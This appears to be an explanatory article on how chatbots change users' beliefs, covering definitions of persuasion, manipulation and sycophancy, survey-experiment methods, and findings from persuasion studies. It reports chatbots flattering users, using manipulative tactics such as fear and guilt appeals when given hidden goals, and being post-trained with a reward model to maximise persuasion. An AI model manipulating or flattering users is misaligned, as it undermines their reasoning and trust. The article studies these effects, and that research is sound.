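# How chatbots change users' beliefs, and why the effect may show only after launch

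## What does it mean for a chatbot to shift a user's beliefs?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. People use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for facts, advice, drafts and company, and some of them end the conversation with a different opinion than they had at the start. Psychologists, computer scientists and the companies that make chatbots study how often this happens, how large the changes are and what causes them.

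A chatbot has shifted a user's belief if she now holds a different view from the one she would have held without the conversation, or holds the same view with more or less confidence. This comparison is needed because people also change their minds after reading the news or sleeping on a question. Suppose Ruth's city council wants to charge drivers for entering the centre, and she is mildly in favour, at 60 on a scale from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly for). She asks a chatbot whether the charge is a good idea. If she finishes at 40, she has changed sides and will probably notice. If she finishes at 90, her belief has moved further, but she may well report that the chatbot changed nothing because she was in favour all along.

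### How a chatbot is made, and where influence can enter

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and each stage can affect what Ruth later reads.

A chatbot is built on a language model, a very large set of adjustable numbers that predicts what comes next in a piece of text. In pre-training, developers adjust those numbers until the model predicts well across hundreds of billions of words or more. Some of that text is advertising, campaigning and polemic. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, points out that a model can pick up rhetoric, emotional language and styles of argument from such material. A model that predicts well can still produce fluent false statements, known as hallucinations, and a reader who trusts one ends up with a false belief that nobody planned.

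After pre-training, a model continues text but makes a poor assistant, so developers improve it through post-training. They train it on examples of good answers, then ask people to rate its own answers and adjust it to produce more of the kinds they rated highly. Ratings reflect what people like, which isn't always what is accurate. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, training rewards agreement. Developers could also use the same methods to make a model persuasive. Jones and Bergen describe how a developer might reward a model for convincing its readers, as measured by clicks or by users' agreement in conversation.

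The product built around the model also affects the answers Ruth gets. A company usually gives the model a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the user does not see. A business that builds its service on another company's model can write its own. Many products also add memory, which stores details from earlier conversations. Ruth's chatbot may have stored that she drives to work and has a son with asthma. Those details help it give her a relevant answer, but they would also help it choose the argument most likely to persuade her. Companies keep adjusting models and products after release, so Ruth may get a different answer in autumn from the one she would have got in spring, under the same brand name.

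*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons to treat chatbots as a separate problem from leaflets and television advertisements, which also try to change minds. A chatbot can adjust its approach to each reply. Over a long conversation, it can influence the user in steps too small to notice. And no human reviews most chatbot conversations, whereas anyone can read a leaflet and complain about it.

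### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and sycophancy

Scholars define "persuasion" and related terms in conflicting ways. In the sense now common in research on AI, persuasion is any influence, fair or unfair, that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour and that the person could in principle resist. Threats that leave no real choice count as coercion instead. A dentist who shows a patient an X-ray of a decaying tooth to get him to floss is persuading him fairly, because the patient can look at the evidence and judge.

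Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing a person's ability to reason. For example, a woman might remind her grown son of everything she gave up for him just before she asks him for a loan. Every word may be true, but his guilt keeps him from considering whether he can afford it.

Deception means getting someone to believe something false, as when a used-car seller says a car has never been in an accident, knowing that it has. Many writers treat deception as one kind of manipulation, though *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also describes the view that manipulation is a kind of deception.

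Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate someone at the expense of accuracy. For example, a friend might call a dull novel brilliant to please its author. Sycophancy differs from the other terms because the sycophant need not be trying to change anyone's mind, but it can still shift beliefs by making people more confident in what they already think. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) combined a theoretical model with an experiment and found that when an AI system selects information to fit a user's hypothesis, the user grows more confident in it but gets no closer to the truth. Ruth's confidence, for example, would rise from 60 to 90 just because she heard her own opinion repeated.

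Real conversations mix these things. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and, in the same session, shames the client about his body. Selective use of facts is harder to classify. A chatbot that gives Ruth four true objections to the charge but leaves out four equally good points in its favour has not lied to her. Jones and Bergen doubt that there is a clear line in such cases.

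The word "aimed" raises a further difficulty. Ordinary definitions of lying and manipulation refer to what the speaker believes and intends, and philosophers disagree over whether a language model has beliefs or intentions. Jones and Bergen avoid this problem by asking what produced the behaviour. A model's output may look persuasive because the training text held many examples of persuasion, because post-training rewarded it, or because the prompt included an instruction to persuade. Researchers can investigate each of these causes without settling whether the model believes or intends anything.

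### Who wanted the change?

Ruth may want the chatbot to influence her, a company may want it to, or nobody may have intended it. What counts as more influence than intended depends on which of these is true.

Ruth might write that she leans towards the charge and wants to hear the best case against it. El-Sayed and colleagues note that many people want persuasion when they are being coached, managing their weight or learning new skills. If sound objections take her from 60 to 45, she got what she asked for. The chatbot has gone beyond her request if it moved her with an invented traffic statistic. It has also gone beyond her request if its memory feature recorded her message as a sign that she dislikes the charge, and its answers still leaned against the charge weeks later when she only wanted bus times.

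Now suppose that a chain of city-centre car parks runs a chatbot on its website, using a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The system prompt tells the model to bring up the drawbacks of the charge whenever a customer mentions it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, the business directs its application within them, and the user directs the work subject to both. The chatbot's effect on a customer can therefore go beyond what the business intended, what the user intended, or both. If the model frightened customers when it was told only to mention drawbacks, it did more than the chain intended. If the hidden instruction changed Ruth's opinion at all, the chatbot did more than she intended, because she had come to ask about parking. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* publicly commits the company never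 to use system prompts to compromise objectivity on purpose, but that commitment concerns its own products, such as ChatGPT.

The remaining possibility is a tendency that nobody chose. Ruth asks her plain question of a general-purpose chatbot with no political instructions, and the answers that she and thousands like her receive lean one way, or towards whatever view each of them has let slip. The closest thing to an intention here is the developer's published account of how its models should behave, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec. The first version, presented in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* in May 2024, listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours. The October 2026 version warns against two opposite failures, a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what the user really wants and substitutes its own judgment. *OpenAI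 Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these passages at length.

Models do not fully follow these documents. OpenAI says its models in service "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models of an earlier generation from six companies. It gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 an average of 79% for adherence to OpenAI's rules, and a lower score on avoiding political manipulation. These scores deserve some caution because, in the audit's main comparison, the same model wrote the answers and graded them.

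The documents also describe behaviour without specifying how far a user's opinion should move. An accurate answer will change some people's opinions, and it should. If Ruth thought the congestion charge applied at night and learns that it doesn't, her support will probably rise. So for a tendency that nobody chose, a sensible reading of "more than intended" is the part of the shift that an accurate and even-handed answer to the same question would not have produced. This baseline is hard to measure because people can disagree about what even-handed means for a congestion charge.

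### Why a change of belief is not in itself a harm

People can't learn from a chatbot unless it changes their beliefs. Jones and Bergen cite experiments in which conversations with a model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, a change few people would consider harmful. The experimenters thought this happened partly because the model had information about obscure versions of each theory and the common replies to them.

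A chatbot can harm users either through how it tries to change their beliefs or through the result. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), calls these process harm and outcome harm. On their account, manipulation always involves process harm because it undermines a person's ability to deliberate, even if the attempt fails or the person ends up better off. (Philosophers dispute the details, including whether manipulation has to be hidden.) Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action goes against the person's interests.

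Honest persuasion can also cause harm. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine good arguments persuading someone to give a child a nutritious meal, when that person can't know the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. This matters for measurement because the size of a change in opinion, taken alone, doesn't show whether a chatbot gave a useful explanation or deceived the user.

### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and what happens to its users

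People often run together three claims about a chatbot's influence, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others.

Capability is what a model can do when someone instructs it to persuade. To measure it, researchers might instruct a model to turn Ruth against the congestion charge, have her talk to it for ten minutes, and compare her final position with that of similar people who had no such conversation. Efficacy is the usual term for how far the messages actually change beliefs or behaviour.

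Tendency is what the model does when nobody has asked it to persuade. Researchers study it by examining the chatbot's answer to Ruth's question, along with thousands of answers to similar questions, for pressure, flattery or slant. Part of tendency is propensity, the rate at which a model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. But propensity excludes some kinds of influence. A chatbot that always puts the cost to drivers first and the cleaner air last may sway people in one direction without using any tactic that a reviewer would flag.

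The real-world effect is the change in beliefs among everyone who uses the product. Most users will never ask about the charge. Some will ask, skim two lines and close the window. Others will come back every evening for a month, or check the answer against the local paper. Ruth's ten minutes in an experiment can't show how many users are in each group.

Akbulut and colleagues provide direct evidence that a chatbot with a greater propensity to manipulate does not necessarily have greater efficacy in changing beliefs. They ran nine experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked to a model told to pursue a hidden goal using specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked to a model that had a hidden goal but was not told to manipulate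 and was explicitly told not to deceive. A comparison group read information cards. In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other.

Participants who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs, while those who encountered attacks on an opposing group were more likely to. These are correlations, and stubborn participants may have prompted more appeals to fear or guilt.

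The 8.8% comes from a model that still had a hidden goal to pursue, so it isn't quite the rate at which the model manipulates people unasked. Ruth asks an ordinary chatbot an ordinary question, with no hidden goal involved. The experiments also don't measure a real-world effect. The researchers recruited participants through crowd-working sites and required everyone who talked to the model to exchange at least five rounds of messages with it. This design made exposure, meaning whether a user in fact receives the persuasive content, close to complete.

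In ordinary use, exposure may be tiny, and the average effect depends heavily on it. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users ask about congestion charges in a given month, one answer in ten is slanted against the charges, and a slanted answer moves its reader 5 points on Ruth's scale. If nobody else moves, the average change across all users is 0.02 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.01 points, which no survey would detect. But if the chatbot has 100 million users, 200,000 of them have moved 5 points in the same direction.

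## How is a change of belief measured?

Researchers can't observe what Ruth would have believed if she had never talked to the chatbot, so they estimate it from people who started out much like her and did not have the conversation. Most of the evidence on chatbots and belief comes from survey experiments that make this comparison.

### A survey experiment, step by step

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed the usual plan in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Each participant read a statement about British policy and rated their agreement from 0 to 100. Their score was the average of three such ratings, which reduces the effect of a careless click. Software then randomly assigned participants to talk with an AI system instructed to persuade them, a human persuader, or, in the control group, ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. The typical persuasive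 conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. Everyone then gave a second rating, and in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers invited them back for another.

Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the people who have a political argument and those who make small talk, and a news story that breaks that week reaches both groups. If participants had picked their own partners, the two groups would have differed by more than chance.

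Suppose 1,000 people take part in an experiment on Ruth's congestion charge, 500 in each group. The treated group, which talks to a persuasive chatbot, moves from an average of 40 to 50. The control group moves from 40 to 42, perhaps because answering the question made people think about it. The chatbot can't take credit for those 2 points, so its effect is

(50 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 8 points.

Real groups rarely start at exactly the same level. If the treated group had started at 42, comparing final ratings would still give 8 points, but comparing changes would give 6. Researchers usually estimate how much of the initial gap to subtract by fitting a regression, an equation that predicts the second rating from the first rating and the group. If 80% of a gap in first ratings typically carries over to the second, they subtract 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points from the 8 and get 6.4.

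Adjusting for the first rating also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the ratings in the original example have a standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely they vary, of 25 points. Final ratings alone would give an estimate of 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.9 to 11.1. (An interval calculated this way contains the true effect in about 95 of 100 repeated experiments.) If people's first and final ratings correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first narrows the interval to between 6.1 and 9.9.

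Asking twice can shrink the measured effect, because people may stick to their first answer to seem consistent. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) reran six political science experiments on 13,163 American adults from three survey panels, randomly varying whether people answered the key question once or twice. Asking twice gave a smaller effect in 16 of the 18 comparisons, though many of the differences could be due to chance. For example, telling participants on the recruitment site Prolific that foreign aid takes about 1% of the federal budget raised support for it by 11 points out of 100 when they answered once, and by 7 when they answered twice. Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most studies, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the reduction in the effect.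 On this evidence, before-and-after experiments with chatbots probably understate the immediate effect a little.

### Points, standard deviations and odds

Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD). Here that gives 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32 SD. This lets readers compare results from a 100-point scale with results from a five-point one, but the converted figure depends on who took part. If participants mostly agreed with each other and the SD was 16, the same 8-point effect would be 0.5 SD.

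Other studies count people who change sides. In the Google DeepMind experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, Akbulut and colleagues recorded a "flip" when someone who started on the opposite side from the one the model argued for ended up across the midpoint of 50. They reported the result as an odds ratio. Suppose 30 of 100 people flip after talking to a chatbot and 20 of 100 flip in the comparison group. The odds of flipping are 30 to 70 in one group and 20 to 80 in the other, so the odds ratio is

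(30 ÷ 70) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) ≈ 1.7.

The odds ratio of 1.7 means that 1.5 times as many people flipped, a difference of 10 percentage points, though it is easy to misread as 1.7 times as many. An odds ratio also doesn't show how common the change is. If 3 people in 1,000 flip instead of 2, the odds ratio is about 1.5, but the chatbot has flipped only one more person in 1,000. The midpoint is also a crude boundary, because a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip and a move from 5 to 45 doesn't.

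### Compared with what?

The 8-point effect came from a comparison with people who never discussed the charge. A different comparison group would give a different number for the same chatbot, as in this invented example.

| Comparison group | Its final average | Difference from 50 | Question the difference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation, or a chat about something else | 42 | 8 | Does discussing the charge with this chatbot change views at all? |
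| A static text about the charge | 46 | 4 | Does the chatbot change views more than reading does? |
| A neutral chatbot that discusses the charge even-handedly | 47 | 3 | How much of the change would a fair answer not have produced? |
| An earlier version of the same chatbot | 49 | 1 | Did the update change the chatbot's influence? |

A chat about something else is a better control than no conversation, because it accounts for the time and effort of talking to a machine. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, the control group discussed the American medical system, firefighters, or cats versus dogs. But with this kind of control, the measured effect still includes everything people learn about the topic. If an even-handed chatbot also moved people to 50, an even-handed answer would be enough to explain all 8 points of the change.

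Researchers also use static texts to test whether conversation is more persuasive than older media. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had some participants read a 200-word message from GPT-4o and others talk to the same model. The conversation was 41% more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements.

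A text given to a comparison group can itself change beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues gave their comparison group information cards that argued for one side, so an odds ratio of 1 in their results means that the model was as persuasive as the cards, not that it had no effect. The cards were unusually persuasive in the health experiments, which may partly explain why the model looked weakest there. Even with a balanced text, it would be unclear whether the chatbot changed people's beliefs more because it was slanted or because they could ask it questions.

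Only comparisons with a neutral chatbot or an earlier version of the model help show whether a deployed model influences people more than it should. The neutral chatbot has to discuss the same subject, though some researchers, confusingly, also call a chat about cats a "neutral" control. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) made such a comparison in a side test in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to present it favourably or to weigh its pros and cons. Views in the two groups ended up 0.168 SD apart, which is a fair estimate of the slant's effect. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) made a similar comparison for shopping, between a chatbot that listed sponsored products first but described them neutrally and one that actively promoted them.

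An earlier version of the chatbot is an easier baseline to agree on, because nobody has to define even-handedness. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared two releases of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training, and the March 2025 release was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 one. Both had instructions to persuade, so the result shows how persuasive they can be. To learn about ordinary use, a developer would repeat the comparison without those instructions. But the earlier version may be slanted too, and if both versions push people equally hard, the difference will be zero and the comparison won't detect the slant.

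A developer can combine the designs. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared each of two chatbots, a baseline and a more sycophantic one, with the same control, then tested whether the two effects differed. This requires a large sample, because the differences that matter most here tend to be the smallest. All else equal, detecting a difference of 1 point takes 64 times as many participants as detecting one of 8 points.

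### When some people never receive the message

In a live product, the calculation needs another step because only some users encounter a given argument. Suppose a company randomly gives half its users a version that argues for the congestion charge whenever the subject comes up. Comparing users who saw the argument with users who didn't would be misleading, because people who ask about the charge probably care more about it to begin with.

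The intention-to-treat effect avoids this mistake. It is the average outcome for everyone assigned to the changed version, minus the average for everyone assigned to the ordinary one, whether or not they ever met the argument. Say it is 2 points. Say also that 60% of users with the changed version met the argument, as did 10% of users with the ordinary version, which sometimes makes the same case. The effect on the people reached is then the intention-to-treat effect divided by the difference in exposure:

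2 ÷ (0.60 − 0.10) = 4 points.

One in ten users would encounter the argument with either version and four in ten with neither, so the version they are assigned makes no difference to them. The other half would encounter it with only one of the versions. If the average change across all users is 2 points and comes entirely from this half, their beliefs must have moved by an average of 4 points.

That sorting depends on two assumptions. The first, the exclusion restriction, is that assignment affects beliefs only through exposure. It would fail if the changed version also slanted its answers about parking and nobody counted those answers as exposure. If those answers pushed beliefs in the same direction, they would inflate the 4 points. The second, monotonicity, is that no user encounters the argument only because she has the ordinary version.

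Even when both hold, the 4 points apply only to the half of users whose exposure depended on the version. These users may differ from the enthusiasts who would have heard the argument anyway. The formula also treats a passing remark and an hour's debate as the same exposure. Velez and colleagues used this formula in their eight-week field experiment, in which assignment raised exposure by 51 percentage points.

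### Do the answers reflect real beliefs?

Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested this with more than 12,000 participants in five experimental designs. Telling people what the experimenters expected did not change the results. A blog post, *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), reports a less reassuring explanation from a researcher named Sood: online participants may be too inattentive to notice what the experimenters expect. If Sood is right, the finding applies less to a 14-minute conversation, which is hard to get through without paying attention.

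Researchers can also measure how much participants change their answers to please the experimenter by hinting at the answer the experimenter wants, a method de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) proposed in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*. Suppose treated participants average 49 after a hint to go low and 51 after a hint to go high, and control participants average 41 and 43. The treatment's effect without this pressure should then lie between 49 − 43 = 6 and 51 − 41 = 10 points. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a later review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that the likely impact is limited and that good design normally deals with it.

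With chatbots, the bias could also go in the opposite direction, because participants who work out an experiment's purpose may resist being persuaded. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 participants in which disclosing that the chatbot was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they want to hear. That is reasonable, but it applies only to the part of the effect that lasted. Among the conversations they followed up, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. Politeness could account for some of that 11-point drop, though forgetting probably accounts for more. More of the effect remains over shorter periods. In the 2025 study of GPT-4o, 36 to 42% remained after one month. In an experiment on immigration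 by Chen and colleagues, 57% remained after five weeks, as the effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 points on a five-point scale. A rating taken minutes after one conversation is therefore a poor guide to what the person will think a year later.

A sincere answer may still not predict what someone does. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) invited participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was only 0.05. In a second study, which compared eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. With so few cases, the studies could have missed a moderately strong relationship. It is more telling that supplying facts about the issue, one of the eight strategies,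 was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures. Many of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause, whose answers on a belief scale would have changed little.

Asking people how persuasive a message seems is even less reliable. Chen and colleagues point out that these ratings rarely correlate with how much the message changes minds.

### Who is in the average?

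Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but dropout can make them less so. If a pushy chatbot drives away the people it irritates, it will look more persuasive than it is, because only those who stay are measured. In the four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, 3.5 to 5.0% of participants dropped out after meeting their partner, and in two of the four the dropout rate differed between groups.

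A method called Lee bounds estimates how much uneven dropout could distort the result. Suppose 95% of the treated group and 90% of the control group finish. The method treats about one in 19 of the treated finishers as people who would have left if they had been in the control group. Researchers can't tell which ones, so they calculate the effect twice, first without the highest 1/19 of the treated ratings and then without the lowest 1/19 instead. The true effect for people who would have stayed in either group should lie between the two results. The AI remained more persuasive than the human persuaders under this test.

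Far more people drop out before follow-up surveys. Chen and colleagues began with 5,198 participants and heard from 3,412 of them five weeks later. It is reassuring when every group loses the same share of people, as in the eight-week experiment, where 81% of each group answered the final survey. But the people who drop out of one group can still differ from those who drop out of another. Velez and colleagues therefore also checked whether the mix of people who answered differed between groups, and found no sign that it did.

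The people who stay are often practised survey-takers. Jordan and colleagues found that the median participant from Prolific had taken 30 surveys in the previous month, compared with 2 for AmeriSpeak, a panel that recruits Americans at random. All six of their experiments still showed effects in the same direction in every sample, so professional participants may distort the size of an effect more than its direction. Nationality may matter more. When Akbulut and colleagues compared outcomes in India with those in Britain and the United States, 22 of 24 tests showed a significant difference. Studies also pay people for their attention, while a product has to hold its users' interest, and changing the panel doesn't remove that difference.

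The same average effect can come from different patterns of change. An average of 8 points could mean that everyone moved by 8, or that one person in ten moved by 80 and the rest did not move. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. If a sycophantic chatbot pushes supporters of the charge up 10 points and an equal number of opponents down 10, the average effect is zero. Researchers can detect this by measuring change in the direction each person already leaned, or by checking whether the ratings have spread out.

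A scale can also hide effects when many people start at the top of it. In the American election experiment reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, at least half of Trump's supporters already put their chance of voting at 100%. Among his other supporters, talking to a pro-Trump chatbot instead of a pro-Harris one raised the figure by 4.0 points. Among those who started at 100%, the difference was 0.8 points.

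Looking at subgroups helps if researchers choose them in advance. When there is no real effect, a search through 49 subgroups will still find, on average, two or three that look significant by chance. Subgroups also can't show which individuals changed because of the chatbot, since no experiment observes the same person both with and without the conversation. The sample may also miss rare cases. If a chatbot badly misleads one user in 10,000, a treated group of 500 has only about a 5% chance of including such a user.

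## How persuasive are chatbots that are told to persuade?

When researchers instruct a chatbot to change people's minds on a political issue, a conversation of ten to fifteen minutes typically shifts their views by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. Campaign advertisements and expert human persuaders have smaller effects in similar experiments. Most of the change disappears within a few months. These results measure how persuasive chatbots can be, because the researchers chose the side and told the model to argue for it.

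### Conspiracy theories, policies and candidates

Much of this research follows from an experiment on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) contrasts this approach with ordinary fact-checks, which can't respond to a person's particular reasons for a belief.

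Most conspiracy theories are false, so the facts supported the chatbot's case, but well-informed people disagree on political questions. Hackenburg and colleagues studied such questions in the 2025 experiments that also compared conversation with static text. The experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues, with a balance of left-wing and right-wing positions. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid. The average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who were initially opposed.

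Before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned voters to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the American think tank AEI, more than 2,000 people took part in the American experiment, for about six minutes each, and the chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. In Canada and Poland, the shifts among opposing voters were closer to 10 points. The effect was probably smaller in the United States because voters had already heard so much about Trump and Harris.

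Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertisements in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025 they recruited 12,988 Americans. Some watched a video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay. Others discussed the proposal with a chatbot, and a control group watched something unrelated. The video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On a second issue, a $15 minimum wage, the chatbots raised opposition by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. That estimate is weaker evidence because a technical fault left the video blank, so the researchers adjusted a result from their earlier study instead.

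These percentages count people who ended up on one side, so they aren't comparable with the 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. People also spent far longer with the chatbots than with the video. In the median conversation the chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns, while the video lasted a minute at most. A campaign would want to know the effect per minute of attention, which might be larger for the video.

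In November 2025 Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment with 6,157 people and newer models. This time the chatbots always argued against the participant's view. Across both experiments, which covered seven models from four companies, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok 4 the least, but the gaps between models were fairly small. On college fees in the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 22.4 points and Grok 4 scored 18.8, so even the weakest chatbot was more persuasive than the video.

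### Size, training, instructions and personal data

Larger models are somewhat more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model was associated with 1.6 more points of persuasion. By that estimate, a model trained with a hundred times the computation of the largest they tested would be 3.2 points more persuasive. The two releases of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart, so a developer can increase persuasion more by changing the post-training than by building a much larger model.

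The researchers also post-trained models to persuade, in two ways. They trained some models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, but this made no significant difference. For the other method, they trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, using 56,283 conversations to teach it to predict how much a reply would change the reader's views. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

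This selection added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of two openly available Llama models. The smaller one, which can run on a good laptop, rose from about 6 to 9 points, matching the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build a highly persuasive model. That seems right, although a version of GPT-4o did the scoring here. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that the reward model had little to choose from.

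The models' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques that campaigners regard highly did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive, including deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the other person's experiences and listens without judging.

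Asking for facts may not make every model more persuasive. Chen and colleagues used the same instruction in their first experiment and found no overall benefit. The instruction slightly helped three of the models, but GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 points to 12.7.

Personal data made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no method added more than 1. This is evidence against the common fear that a chatbot will persuade people mainly by exploiting a profile of them. But even without a profile, a chatbot can respond to what a user tells it. If Ruth mentions her son's asthma, it can talk about air quality. The experiments measured how much the extra data added to this ordinary tailoring, and a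 product that remembers months of conversations has much more data than these models did.

### Against debaters and canvassers

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues looked for people who could persuade better than AI. Participants discussed British policy by text and were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The researchers gave the human persuaders time to prepare and incentives to do well. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, and the best could win £1,000.

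| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Eight further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

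The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them. It also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The best individual debater, who had been coached, scored 9.9 points, 4.0 points behind the AI. Among people who began on the opposite side, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up agreeing with it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of debaters.

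The setting favoured the AI, because canvassers usually work face to face and here they had to type to strangers, with copying and pasting disabled. A doctor or an old friend might also be more persuasive than any stranger. The result is strong evidence about text conversations between strangers, but much weaker evidence about persuasion in general.

### Many claims, quickly

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that these differences explained the AI's lead, so they tested a version that kept its replies to about 55 words and waited about 92 seconds before sending each one. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0. People talked to the slower AI for just as long, so boredom doesn't explain the drop.

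The handicap also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings fell most for the strength of the arguments and how much they had learned, and about half as much for enjoying the conversation and feeling understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The 2025 experiments had also linked each additional claim to about 0.3 points more persuasion.

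Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim might add a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, such as, for Ruth, the effect of traffic on asthma. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims.

*Just the Facts*, the experiment on conspiracy beliefs that used chats about cats and dogs as a control, tested the role of evidence more directly. Telling the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument reduced its effect by 7.2 points, and was the only variation tested that clearly weakened it. Telling the chatbot to be brief halved the number of words and removed about a third of the claims, but did not clearly make it less persuasive.

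That last result looks like a problem for the explanation based on the number of claims, but it probably isn't. In the contest with debaters, persuasiveness rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 10 claims to 20 helped about as much as going from 20 to 40. Cutting claims from 37 to 12 cost the AI 4.2 points. On the same curve, losing a third of the claims would cost only about

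4.2 × ln(3/2) ÷ ln(37/12) ≈ 1.5 points,

which the conspiracy experiment was too small to detect.

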